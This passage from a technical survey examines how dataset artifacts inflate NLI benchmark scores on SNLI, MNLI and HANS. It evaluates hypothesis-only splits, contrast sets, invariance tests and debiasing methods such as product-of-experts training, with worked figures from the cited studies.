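Gururangan and colleagues made such a comparison by splitting the SNLI and MNLI test sets. They called a pair "easy" if their hypothesis-only fastText model labelled it correctly, and "hard" if it did not. They then trained three models on the full pairs: DA and ESIM, which McCoy's group later tested on HANS, and DIIN, which compares the words of the two sentences in a grid. None of the three has a pretrained encoder like BERT. The last column is calculated from the other three.

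| Test set | Model | All pairs | Easy | Hard | Implied share of easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DA | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 67% |
| SNLI | ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 68% |
| SNLI | DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 67% |
| MNLI matched | DA | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% | 55% |
| MNLI matched | ESIM | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% | 55% |
| MNLI matched | DIIN | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% | 55% |
| MNLI mismatched | DA | 72.1% | 85.7% | 56.2% | 54% |
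| MNLI mismatched | ESIM | 73.1% | 85.2% | 58.9% | 54% |
| MNLI mismatched | DIIN | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% | 54% |

The full score is a weighted average of the other two:

full = *w* × easy + (1 − *w*) × hard

Here *w* is the share of easy pairs, which by definition equals the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model. For DA on SNLI, *w* is 0.67, and 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 84.8, which matches the published 84.7 apart from rounding. On MNLI, the implied shares are one or two points higher than fastText's published accuracy.

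Gururangan's group concluded that most of the models' success comes from the easy pairs and that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The first claim is true but proves little, because most SNLI pairs are easy. Easy pairs make up about 73% of DA's correct answers on SNLI and 67% of all the pairs. The gap between easy and hard scores, which is between 21 and 30 points in every row of the table, is better evidence that the models rely on artifacts.

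### Why the hard score is too low

DA's hard score on SNLI probably understates its real ability, so the gap between its full and hard scores (84.7 − 69.4 = 15.3 points) probably overstates the inflation. The hard set consists of pairs that a model that knows the cues labeled incorrectly, so it contains a disproportionate number of misleading cues. Gururangan's group noted that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves a set where the word mostly appears in neutral and entailing pairs. A model that gives the word even a little weight will do worse on this set than on one where "no" is uninformative.

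Even if the hypotheses carried no information about the labels, a hypothesis-only model would get a third of the pairs right by luck, and those pairs would count as easy. A rough estimate of DA's score without the cues therefore gives its accuracy on easy pairs a weight of one third and its accuracy on hard pairs a weight of two thirds, which yields (92.4 + 2 × 69.4) / 3 = 77.1%. By this estimate, the inflation is 7.6 points, half of what the hard score suggests. For all three models, it is about 7 points on SNLI and 5 or 6 on the matched half of MNLI. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that cues alone cause the gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs.

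Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used a stricter split in *HypoNLI*, which makes the difference between absent and misleading cues easier to see. They collected short word patterns that appear with the same label in more than 80% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing them. A test pair is easy if all its patterns point to the correct label, and hard if every pattern points to a wrong label. For example, the pair with the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat" is hard because the premise entails it, but "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral.

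The smaller RoBERTa scored 91.7% on the whole SNLI test set, 98.9% on the easy pairs and 75.8% on the hard ones. Most test pairs are neither easy nor hard by this definition, because they contain either no strong pattern or conflicting ones. There are 1,760 easy pairs and 327 hard ones, so the model's accuracy on the rest works out at about 90.7%. (The paper lists the two counts in the opposite order, but patterns that are usually right must produce more easy pairs than hard ones.) The inflation is 16 points measured against the hard pairs and one point measured against the rest, though weaker cues may still help the model there.

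Hard pairs may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues. When the annotators who checked a pair overruled its writer, the hypothesis still has wording typical of the label the writer intended, so the pair is likely to end up in the hard set. The correct label for such pairs is often debatable, and even a model that used no shortcuts would be marked wrong on some of them.

Results for a prompted model are consistent with learned cues causing only part of the gap between easy and hard pairs. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI pairs, using the split from Gururangan's group. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy pairs and 83.1% on the hard ones. GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. Its gap was two thirds as large as RoBERTa's, although it had less opportunity to learn SNLI's cues. It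 may still have seen the dataset in pretraining. On SEA-NLI, Gemma's F1 score also fell by about ten points from the normal set to the hard set, even though the hypotheses alone gave it almost no help on either.

There are also reasons to think the estimates are too low. FastText misses some cues in the hypotheses, and the split ignores cues that involve both sentences. Ignatev's group ranked the hypotheses for each premise by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and this ranking predicted 39% of the labels in the easy sample and 45% in the hard one. "Hard" examples can therefore still contain cues, as Feng and colleagues had already shown by adding a single noun to the hypothesis.

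A smaller gap does not always mean less reliance on cues, either. Liu's group found that RoBERTa scores 82.7% on the hard SNLI pairs from Gururangan's group, nine points below its score on the full test set. DA's score drops by 15 points. These scores imply that RoBERTa is wrong on about 17% of hard pairs and 4% of easy ones, while DA is wrong on 31% and 8%. Both models are about four times as likely to be wrong on a hard pair as on an easy one. RoBERTa's gap is smaller mainly because it makes fewer errors on both hard and easy pairs.

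### Real inference on easy pairs

A model given the premise may use it even on easy pairs. If the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis an animal, the model can get the label from the cue "animal", from the meaning of "dog", or from both. Counting all the easy pairs as inflation would leave DA with a score of only 23% on SNLI, which is far too low for a model that gets 69% of the hard pairs right.

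Besides rewriting premises, Srikanth and Rudinger compared RoBERTa with a version trained only on hypotheses. The model trained on both premises and hypotheses was generally more confident in the correct label, so the premises must have helped.

Ignatev's group tried to measure the use of cues directly by replacing every premise with "Something is happening." This premise contains almost no information, so a model can match the original label only by using the hypothesis or by luck. RoBERTa gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy pairs but only 28.1% of the hard ones, a gap of 23 points. The gap would be 100 points for a model that copied fastText's answers and zero for one that didn't use the cues, so on this scale RoBERTa follows the cues about a quarter of the time.

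The gap shows how often the models base predictions on the hypothesis alone when the premise is empty. The researchers interpret it as showing how often they do so in general, but a model may well rely less on cues in the hypothesis when the premise is informative.

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, got a different result when they removed the premises from MNLI. RoBERTa and BERT scored between 35% and 36%, about the same as always giving the most common label. Aspillaga et al. took this as evidence that the models relate the two sentences to each other. However, a model that gives the same label whenever the premise is missing would also score 35%, regardless of how it handles normal input.

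### Brittleness and contrast sets

Inflation describes a model's total score, while brittleness describes its behavior on individual examples. A model is brittle if a small edit changes the correct label but not the model's prediction. For instance, RoBERTa would be brittle on the idiom "knocked out cold" if it accepted both "knocked unconscious" and "knocked out into the cold air" as paraphrases.

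A contrast set tests whether a model relies on artifacts. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to ordinary test examples, usually changing the label. The edits keep most of the wording, so most artifacts remain, and a model that relies on them will tend to predict the wrong label. The experts worked without checking a model's predictions so that the set wouldn't reflect that model's quirks. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

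A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it labels every version correctly, including the original. It can be far lower than accuracy. Take 100 sets with four versions each, and a model that gets 320 of the 400 versions right. Its accuracy is 80%, but its consistency depends on where the 80 errors fall:

- If each error is in a different set, only 20 sets are free of errors and consistency is 20%.
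- If the errors fill 20 whole sets, consistency is 80%.
- If they are scattered at random, consistency is about 0.8⁴, or 41%.

Even random errors make a consistency score lower than accuracy, so the score should be compared with what random errors would give. Gardner's group built contrast sets for ten datasets, none of which is an NLI corpus like SNLI or MNLI. The table shows four of them, and its last column estimates the consistency expected from random errors by multiplying the accuracies.

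| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency | If errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence about two photos true? (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% | about 28% |
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79% |
| Does an argument support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77% |
| Which word does a phrase modify? (UD English) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 30% |

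The 30% consistency on NLVR2 is about what the two accuracies would produce if errors on the original and edited examples were independent, so the 15-point drop in accuracy between them is better evidence of inflation. On UD English, consistency is well below the level that independent errors would produce. For example, the phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but it modifies "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser tends to make the same choice in both sentences, so it gets one right and the other wrong.

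Gardner's group tested people on four of the datasets. On three, people scored 0.4 to 3 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals, and on the fourth, a reading comprehension dataset, they scored 7 points lower. The edited examples are thus not much harder for people, although the people tested were the researchers themselves. A high score on the edited examples is weaker evidence about a model than a low score, because a few edits cannot cover every way in which the label might change.

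A small NLI test by Ignatev's group has a similar structure. Each of its 100 premises, such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs", comes with one entailed hypothesis ("The girl laughs") and one that is not entailed ("The dog laughs"). Both hypotheses overlap equally with the premise. RoBERTa got 65.5% of the 200 pairs right. The group did not publish its consistency, the share of premises for which it got both pairs right, but the accuracy implies a figure between 31% and 65%. A model that always predicted "entailment" would have 50% accuracy and zero consistency.

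### Edits that keep the label

Invariance tests check for the opposite fault. They edit an example without changing its correct label and check whether the model changes its answer anyway. A model that ignored every edit would pass these tests but fail on any contrast set, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

The team behind *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* built such tests by adding statements that are always true. People agreed with the official label on 91% of a sample with "and true is true" added to the hypothesis, so the addition does not seem to confuse them. The team also added "and false is not true" to hypotheses, to see whether the word "not" misleads models, and added "and true is true" five times to premises, to test the effect of length. Aspillaga's group later ran the same tests on larger pretrained models. These are the accuracies on the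 matched half of MNLI:

| Model | Unchanged | Hypothesis "and true is true" | Hypothesis "and false is not true" | Longer premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pre-BERT model | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% |

Adding a few irrelevant words to the end of the hypothesis lowered the pretrained models' scores by 18 to 31 points, whereas a much longer addition to the premise lowered them by less than three. The cause of these failures is unclear. The older models and BERT mostly switched to "neutral", while RoBERTa's errors were mostly neutral pairs that it labelled "entailment". If "not" had triggered a learned association with contradiction, the models should have predicted "contradiction" more often.

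Falling word overlap does not fully explain the errors either. When Aspillaga's group added up to five copies of "and true is true" to the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points with one copy, then rose with each further copy, almost back to normal. If overlap fully explained the errors, accuracy should have kept falling, because each copy reduces overlap further. Perhaps the models filter out a long repetition as irrelevant but process a single odd clause as meaningful.

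Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, used more natural edits. Slang such as "gonna" for "going to" hardly mattered, lowering accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The other edits replaced words with emoji or added a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the hypothesis:

| Model and test data | Unchanged | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ELECTRA, SNLI | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 75.9% |
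| Large RoBERTa, SNLI | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| Small ELECTRA, MNLI | 81.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| Large RoBERTa, MNLI | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |

ELECTRA's vocabulary contains no emoji, so its tokenizer replaces them all with the same "unknown" token and the model cannot distinguish them. Its errors on emoji therefore have little to do with shortcuts. Fillers such as "deadass" are more like a misleading cue. The tokenizer can represent "deadass", but ELECTRA predicted a contradiction for "boys play football deadass" even though the premise clearly entails that boys play football.

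The same emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy", so replacing words with emoji may make a premise about a man and a hypothesis about a boy identical, and the original label may no longer be right. Aluguvelly's claim that the edits preserve meaning, and that the whole drop therefore comes from the change in surface form, goes too far for emoji.

None of these drops measures score inflation. MNLI contains no appended tautologies and no "deadass", so the models lose points because the text is unfamiliar, not because a cue they relied on is missing. A model could therefore fail these tests without an inflated benchmark score, or pass them with a heavily inflated one.

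### Equal scores, different models

A benchmark score can also hide differences between nearly identical models. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI scored within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. They also agreed on most individual MNLI pairs. Of the 9,815 development pairs, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong, and any two models gave the same label to 93% of the pairs on average. Some of the 526 have questionable labels. Others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. Pairs like these limit every model's score in the same way, and too few pairs depend on word order for the scores to distinguish models that use it from those that don't.

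A small lead on the benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose a model. Two of the BERT runs disagree on about 680 development pairs, and if it is random which run is right on each pair, their scores can easily differ by half a point. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) tested how much picking the best run helps, using 1,000 runs of the smaller BERT on MRPC, a dataset of possible paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger BERT, whose runs vary much more, validation scores predicted test scores better.

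Large score differences between kinds of model are more informative. DA, ESIM and DIIN rank in the same order on the hard pairs as on all pairs, in both SNLI and MNLI. The six models that Liu's group tested, from the older InferSent to RoBERTa, also keep the same order on both. Inflation therefore raises all these scores without changing which model is best. RoBERTa also beats BERT by about four points on MNLI and by much more on HANS.

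A sensible way to get a model that handles word order is to fine-tune several times and test each run on pairs where the suspected shortcut fails. The chosen run's accuracy should then be reported on different pairs, since the best of many runs scores well partly by luck. Choosing among runs only helps if at least one has learned the right behaviour, and none of the 100 BERT models had done so for HANS's subsequence pairs.

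## Changing the training to reduce reliance on spurious cues

Researchers have tried to change what a model learns by adding training pairs on which the shortcut fails, or by changing how much the model learns from each existing pair.

### Adding counterexamples

MNLI's training data contain only 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so the obvious remedy is to add more. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs, about 8% of the size of MNLI, from the same thirty templates as HANS, without repeating any HANS pair. They then retrained their four models on MNLI plus these pairs. BERT and ESIM got nearly all of HANS right, and SPINN scored at least 90% on every part of it. But DA, which has no information about word order, got only 26% of the non-entailing lexical overlap pairs right.

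BERT's MNLI score did not fall (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before), and neither did ESIM's. DA's score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, perhaps because DA cannot represent the differences that the new pairs depend on. SPINN's score also fell, by three points, for reasons that are less clear.

A perfect score on familiar templates may only mean that BERT has memorised the templates. McCoy's group therefore ran five more experiments. Each left six of the thirty templates out of the added data and tested the model on those six, so that every template had its turn. These are some of BERT's results, with averages calculated from all thirty:

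| Withheld construction | Correct label | MNLI only | Other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| "The secretary that admired the senator danced" / "The senator danced" | non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
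| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| "Certainly the lawyers resigned" / "The lawyers resigned" | entailment | 100% | 96% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | entailment | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | entailment | 100% | 0% |
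| Average of the 15 non-entailing templates | non-entailment | 12% | 56% |
| Average of the 15 entailing templates | entailment | 98% | 73% |

When McCoy's group withheld the entailing passives, the added data still contained the non-entailing ones, and BERT labeled every passive in the test as non-entailing. When they withheld the non-entailing passives instead, BERT labeled every one as entailing. In both cases, it had apparently replaced the overlap heuristic with a new shortcut, giving any passive premise the label that passives had in the added data.

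On average, the extra pairs mainly made BERT less likely to answer "entailment" on constructions absent from the added data. Its *d′*, which measures how well it separates entailing from non-entailing pairs, was about 0.7 on the withheld templates, no better than the 0.8 it had on HANS before. Its *c*, which measures response bias, moved from about −1.6 to −0.2. BERT did succeed on some withheld constructions, however. The added data for the adverb test contained no sentences of this kind with "probably" or "certainly", yet BERT handled both correctly, so it must have used what it had already learned about the two words.

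McCoy's group also tested BERT on a dataset from other researchers in which the hypothesis swaps the two sides of a comparison. For example, if a cat is not nastier than a dog, it does not follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. HANS contains no comparisons, yet training on HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailing pairs from 28% to 73%. Accuracy on long ones rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. Accuracy on the entailing comparisons stayed at 100%, so the gain here did not come just from predicting "non-entailment" more often.

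### Why idioms respond less

Stowe and colleagues tried the same remedy on idioms, with much less success. They divided the idioms in IMPLI into ten folds, keeping all the pairs for an idiom in the same fold so that the model never trained on the idioms in the test. They tested on one fold and added the others to MNLI step by step, fine-tuning the smaller RoBERTa each time. Accuracy on the non-entailing pairs ended only slightly above chance. Without the extra data, the same model gets about 43% of the silver non-entailing idiom pairs right, so the gain was probably about ten points.

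The mix of labels may matter more than the number of pairs in explaining the difference from the HANS experiment. Nine tenths of the silver idiom pairs is about 21,000 pairs, compared with McCoy's 30,000. But 70% of the silver idiom pairs are entailing, compared with half of the HANS-like pairs, and in most of these entailing idiom pairs the hypothesis shares many words with the premise. Adding all the idiom pairs therefore does little to weaken the model's association between similar sentences and entailment. However, Stowe's group also tried adding only the non-entailing pairs, or only the entailing ones, and reported small improvements in every case.

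A more basic difference is how much a model can infer from each pair. A sentence with its subject and object swapped illustrates a rule that holds for almost any verb and any two nouns. BERT could already tell subjects from objects, so it needed only a few examples to learn that the distinction matters. But learning that the idiom "come clean" means "confess" doesn't help a model interpret "hard cheese", because nothing about cheese suggests bad luck. A model trained on 600 idioms must still get the meaning of a new one from pretraining.

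Training on some idioms could nevertheless affect how a model handles others in two ways. The model could become less likely to label any nearly identical pair as entailment, but it would then also reject some correct paraphrases. Or it could learn to use the idiom meanings that it picked up in pretraining. Stowe's group had predicted poor results on unseen idioms because an idiom's meaning does not come from its parts. Their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that language models are inherently limited in representing such phrases. RoBERTa may not have learned the meanings of enough of the test idioms, and BART did far better on the hand-written pairs after Zeng and colleagues trained it on idiom meanings.

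### Product-of-experts training

Another approach keeps the training pairs and changes what the model learns from them. In product-of-experts training, researchers first train a deliberately biased model that sees only the suspected cues, for example the hypothesis without the premise, or the number of shared words. They then freeze it and train the main model together with it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combine the two models' predictions like this:

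*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

Here *p* contains the main model's probabilities for the labels, and *b* contains the biased model's. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The loss depends on *p̂*, but training adjusts only the main model, which is used alone at test time.

Suppose the premise and hypothesis share all their words. The biased model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9, and the main model gives it 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for entailment and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for non-entailment, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The table compares the resulting loss with the ordinary training loss. The "push" is how strongly the loss drives up the main model's score for the correct label, and it equals one minus the probability the loss uses for that label.

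| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Ordinary push | Product loss | Product push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −log 0.5 = 0.69 | 0.5 | −log 0.9 = 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Non-entailment | −log 0.5 = 0.69 | 0.5 | −log 0.1 = 2.30 | 0.9 |

If the label agrees with the bias, the main model learns almost nothing from the pair because the biased model already predicts the label. If the label disagrees, the main model learns nearly twice as much as it would in ordinary training. It also needs strong evidence from elsewhere in the sentences, because it must give "non-entailment" a probability of 0.9 just to bring the combined prediction to 0.5.

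About nine in ten of MNLI's complete-overlap pairs are entailing. In ordinary training, nine pairs push the undecided model towards "entailment" with a strength of 0.5 each and one pushes it the other way with the same strength, so the model soon learns to predict entailment from overlap. With the product, the nine pairs push with a strength of 0.1 each and the tenth with 0.9, so the two sides cancel. The main model can then lower the loss only by using something other than overlap that separates the tenth pair from the others.

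Clark's group derive the method from Bayes' rule. Let *x*ᵇ be the cue and *x*⁻ᵇ everything else in the pair. If the two are independent of each other once the label *c* is known, then

*p*(*c* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ) × *p*(*c* | *x*ᵇ) / *p*(*c*)

The biased model and the label frequencies supply the last two terms, so the main model has to learn *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ), the prediction from everything but the cue. Researchers can't train that part directly, because they usually can't remove the cue from the sentences. The independence assumption is doubtful for word overlap, since the shared words are also part of the content the main model has to interpret. The derivation therefore explains the aim of the method but doesn't guarantee that the main model will ignore the cue.

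### Results on HANS

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several such methods on BERT and RoBERTa, using the cues that their UNMASK procedure had found in MNLI. None of the models trained on HANS-like pairs, which makes HANS a stricter test here than in McCoy's experiment. The methods work as follows:

- Balanced fine-tuning trains the model further on a sample of MNLI in which each label is equally common with and without each cue.
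- "Just train twice" (JTT) trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the pairs that the first model got wrong.
- SCER constrains the encoder's vectors and gives more weight to the group of pairs with the most errors. It used only one cue, negation.
- Product of experts used a small biased model that sees only which cues are present.
- A weighted version of the product also counts rare combinations of cue and label more heavily.

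The table gives BERT's accuracy on the non-entailing pairs, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS | Entailing pairs | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% (± 9.8) | 1.4% (± 1.2) | 5.3% (± 0.9) | 52.4% | 99% | 0.9 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 27.2% (± 18.1) | 6.2% (± 2.9) | 15.7% (± 1.7) | 56.8% | 97% | 1.0 |
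| JTT | 34.2% (± 6.6) | 25.5% (± 3.6) | 34.0% (± 1.0) | 58.2% | 85% | 0.6 |
| SCER | 36.0% (± 17.4) | 6.7% (± 2.3) | 21.2% (± 4.8) | 59.6% | 98% | 1.2 |
| Product of experts | 54.3% (± 18.9) | 15.3% (± 2.7) | 29.0% (± 1.9) | 63.8% | 95% | 1.2 |
| Weighted product | 55.5% (± 18.5) | 19.3% (± 5.3) | 34.7% (± 0.9) | 65.0% | 93% | 1.2 |

The weighted product had the largest effect, raising the overall score by 12.58 points while lowering the MNLI score by no more than 1.2 points. BERT still labeled nearly two thirds of the non-entailing pairs as entailment. RoBERTa started from a much better score and gained only about four points, reaching 78.6%. JTT improved BERT's score but lowered RoBERTa's by two points.

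The three runs of the plain product differed only in their random seeds, but they got 37%, 51% and 75% of the non-entailing lexical overlap pairs right. A researcher who trained only once could therefore report either a modest gain or a dramatic one. On the subsequence and constituent pairs, the gains are smaller but vary much less between runs.

Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated their cue-removal test on the treated BERT models. Removing a cue still changed the predictions, but the change was about 60% smaller after balanced fine-tuning and 52% smaller after the product (with a standard deviation of 23 points). By this measure, balanced fine-tuning reduces reliance on the cues at least as much as the product does, yet it scores lower on HANS. This may be because the removal test covers all the verified cues, including negation and length, while HANS covers only overlap.

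### Weighting pairs on SNLI

Mathew (2026) reports a much smaller trade-off on SNLI in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*. A small ELECTRA model scored 89.1% after product-of-experts training, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training. Its "bias agreement", the share of test pairs on which it gives the same label as a hypothesis-only model, fell from 49.85% to 45%.

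The method gives each training pair a weight of about 1/*k*^1.5, where *k* is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model assigns to any label. A pair therefore counts for less when the hypothesis-only model is confident, even if that model is wrong. Despite the paper's title, the method does not multiply any predictions, as a true product of experts would. In the worked example, the main model would learn most from the non-entailing pair under a true product of experts, but this method would give that pair less weight.

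The ideal agreement between the two models is the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, not zero, because a perfect model would still agree with the hypothesis-only model wherever it was right. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher value can't belong to the same test, because two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the pairs must agree on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement. If 45.8% is correct, the treatment brought the agreement close to its ideal value, which would be a good result. But 45.8% is unusually low for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, where Román Jaimes got 61.6% with the same kind of model, so many of the dataset's cues probably had no influence on the weights. Mathew's comparison of weighting strengths is a simulation and does not show that 1.5 is the best exponent.

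### Rewriting premises with a language model

Román Jaimes used language models to write counterexamples to the cues in SNLI hypotheses. The procedure starts from examples whose hypothesis contains one of the word pairs that reveal the most about the label, such as "nobody is". GPT-5 mini changes as little of the premise as possible to make a different label correct, without changing the hypothesis. In one example, two boys are jumping on a trampoline and the hypothesis "The boys are outside" is an entailment. The new premise puts the trampoline inside, which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. Two language models then judge each new example, and the program keeps it only if both approve.

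This produced 14,631 new pairs. Román Jaimes took a small ELECTRA model already trained on SNLI and fine-tuned it on these pairs and their originals. A variant called dynamic balanced sampling added an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, redrawn for each pass through the data.

| Training | SNLI | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Plus new pairs and originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
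| Plus new pairs, originals and ordinary SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The consistency scores cover 468 originals, each with its rewritten version. The mixture kept the whole gain and lost only one point on SNLI.

Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss when ordinary pairs are left out to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Another possible cause is an imbalance in the labels. The procedure never makes "neutral" the new label, so neutral pairs fall from a third of the data to a sixth, and a model trained on this mixture may predict "neutral" too rarely on SNLI. Adding ordinary pairs would partly correct this imbalance too.

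How far the improvement generalizes is also uncertain. The test pairs come from the same procedure as the training pairs and contain some of the same cues, much as McCoy's HANS-like pairs matched HANS. A model could have learned how GPT-5 mini tends to edit premises. A contrast set written by people, or one based on different cues, would be a better test. Since the cues are all in the hypothesis, the results also don't show whether the model relies less on word overlap.

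### Training on a model's own pairs

Training data written by language models might reinforce the shortcuts if it isn't designed to counter them. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected this to happen when a model trains on pairs written by a copy of itself. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on MNLI as a classifier and another to write new pairs in the style of MNLI, then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of these pairs. They repeated this with six versions of the classifier, which had been trained on between none and nearly all of MNLI, to see whether the effect depends on how much the classifier has already learned.

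Only the version trained on 20,000 MNLI pairs clearly showed the expected pattern of MNLI scores rising while HANS scores fell. The version trained on nearly all of MNLI also got worse on HANS, but its score did not fall steadily as the synthetic data increased. In most settings, an equal amount of extra MNLI data improved HANS scores more than the synthetic pairs did, or lowered them less.

The make-up of the synthetic data helps explain why the damage was limited. Hypotheses that use only words from the premise make up 3.9% of its entailing pairs, compared with 1.6% in MNLI. But the generator also produced more counterexamples. Among all pairs with this complete overlap, 92% are entailing, compared with 90% in MNLI, so the cue is hardly more reliable.

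As a check, Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that every entailing pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailing lexical overlap pairs then fell towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore strengthen the overlap heuristic, but this generator's unselected output did not do so consistently. A generator that repeats phrases as often as GPT-4 did with the SNLI instructions could have a stronger effect on models' reliance on hypothesis cues, which HANS does not measure.

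### Biases that nobody has identified

A common objection to these methods is that they require knowing the bias beforehand. McCoy's group could write HANS-like pairs only because they already suspected the overlap heuristic, and a biased model built around negation or overlap does not reduce reliance on other cues.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of product of experts in which nobody has to specify the bias. The method trains a weak model on the full input, freezes it, and trains the main model in a product with it. The weak model is expected to pick up the shortcuts, so that the main model learns mostly from the pairs the weak one gets wrong. But the weak model may also learn some real inference. The main model then gets little training on pairs that the weak one solves by inference, and a lot on pairs that are hard because their labels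 are wrong.

UNMASK addresses this differently, by having a language model propose the cues and a program test them. One of Ravuru and Srivastava's comparisons suggests that the list of cues need not be complete. When they gave the biased model only the ten words most strongly associated with a label, which contain no information about overlap, BERT got 40% of the non-entailing lexical overlap pairs right, compared with an average of 9.5% for untreated BERT. With UNMASK's own cues and the same seed, it got 51% right. The 40% and 51% figures each come from a single run, and results differ between seeds by more than eleven points, so it is unclear how much UNMASK's cues helped.

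Models still have to be tested for a cue even when the training method discovers it automatically. Without HANS, Ravuru and Srivastava would not have known that one run of the product classified twice as many overlap pairs correctly as another. The methods also can't supply missing knowledge. Training with a biased model may stop RoBERTa from relying on sentence similarity, but it can't teach RoBERTa that "as right as rain" means perfectly well.

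### Rejecting correct hypotheses

Another objection is that a treated model may get more non-entailing pairs right just by predicting "entailment" less often. Ravuru and Srivastava write that accuracy on HANS's entailing pairs stays above 97% for every method except LEACE, which is not in the table. But HANS has equal numbers of both labels, so their overall and non-entailing scores imply that accuracy on entailing pairs is about 95% for the product, 93% for the weighted product and 85% for JTT. These values are approximate because some of the published figures don't match each other exactly.

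With the product methods, BERT lost about five points on the entailing pairs and gained about thirty on the non-entailing ones, and its *d′* rose from 0.9 to 1.2. The objection applies more to JTT. With that method, BERT's *d′* fell to 0.6, so the model became stricter without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

The worked example shows how product-of-experts training can overcorrect. The pushes cancel only if the biased model's confidence is accurate. Suppose it gives entailment a probability of 0.99 on complete-overlap pairs, but only 90% of them are entailing. A main model with no other evidence will then learn to give entailment a probability of about 0.08 on those pairs. It still relies on overlap, but now treats it as evidence against entailment. Checking the biased model's confidence against the actual label frequencies before training would reduce this risk.

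The danger is greater for idioms than these scores suggest, because correct paraphrases are often also nearly identical to their premises. A method that only makes the model less likely to predict entailment when sentences share words would lower its 87% to 89% accuracy on these paraphrases.

### Cues that the model still encodes

The last objection comes from *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), which found that the more strongly a method pushed a model away from biased predictions, the more of the bias the model's internal vectors encoded. The paper measured this by probing, which means training a separate classifier to detect some property from those vectors. If the classifier can easily tell whether, say, the hypothesis contains a negation, the model encodes that cue.

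This undermines the assumption that better scores on challenge sets come from better internal features. A model that still encodes a cue could also presumably start relying on it again after further training on biased data.

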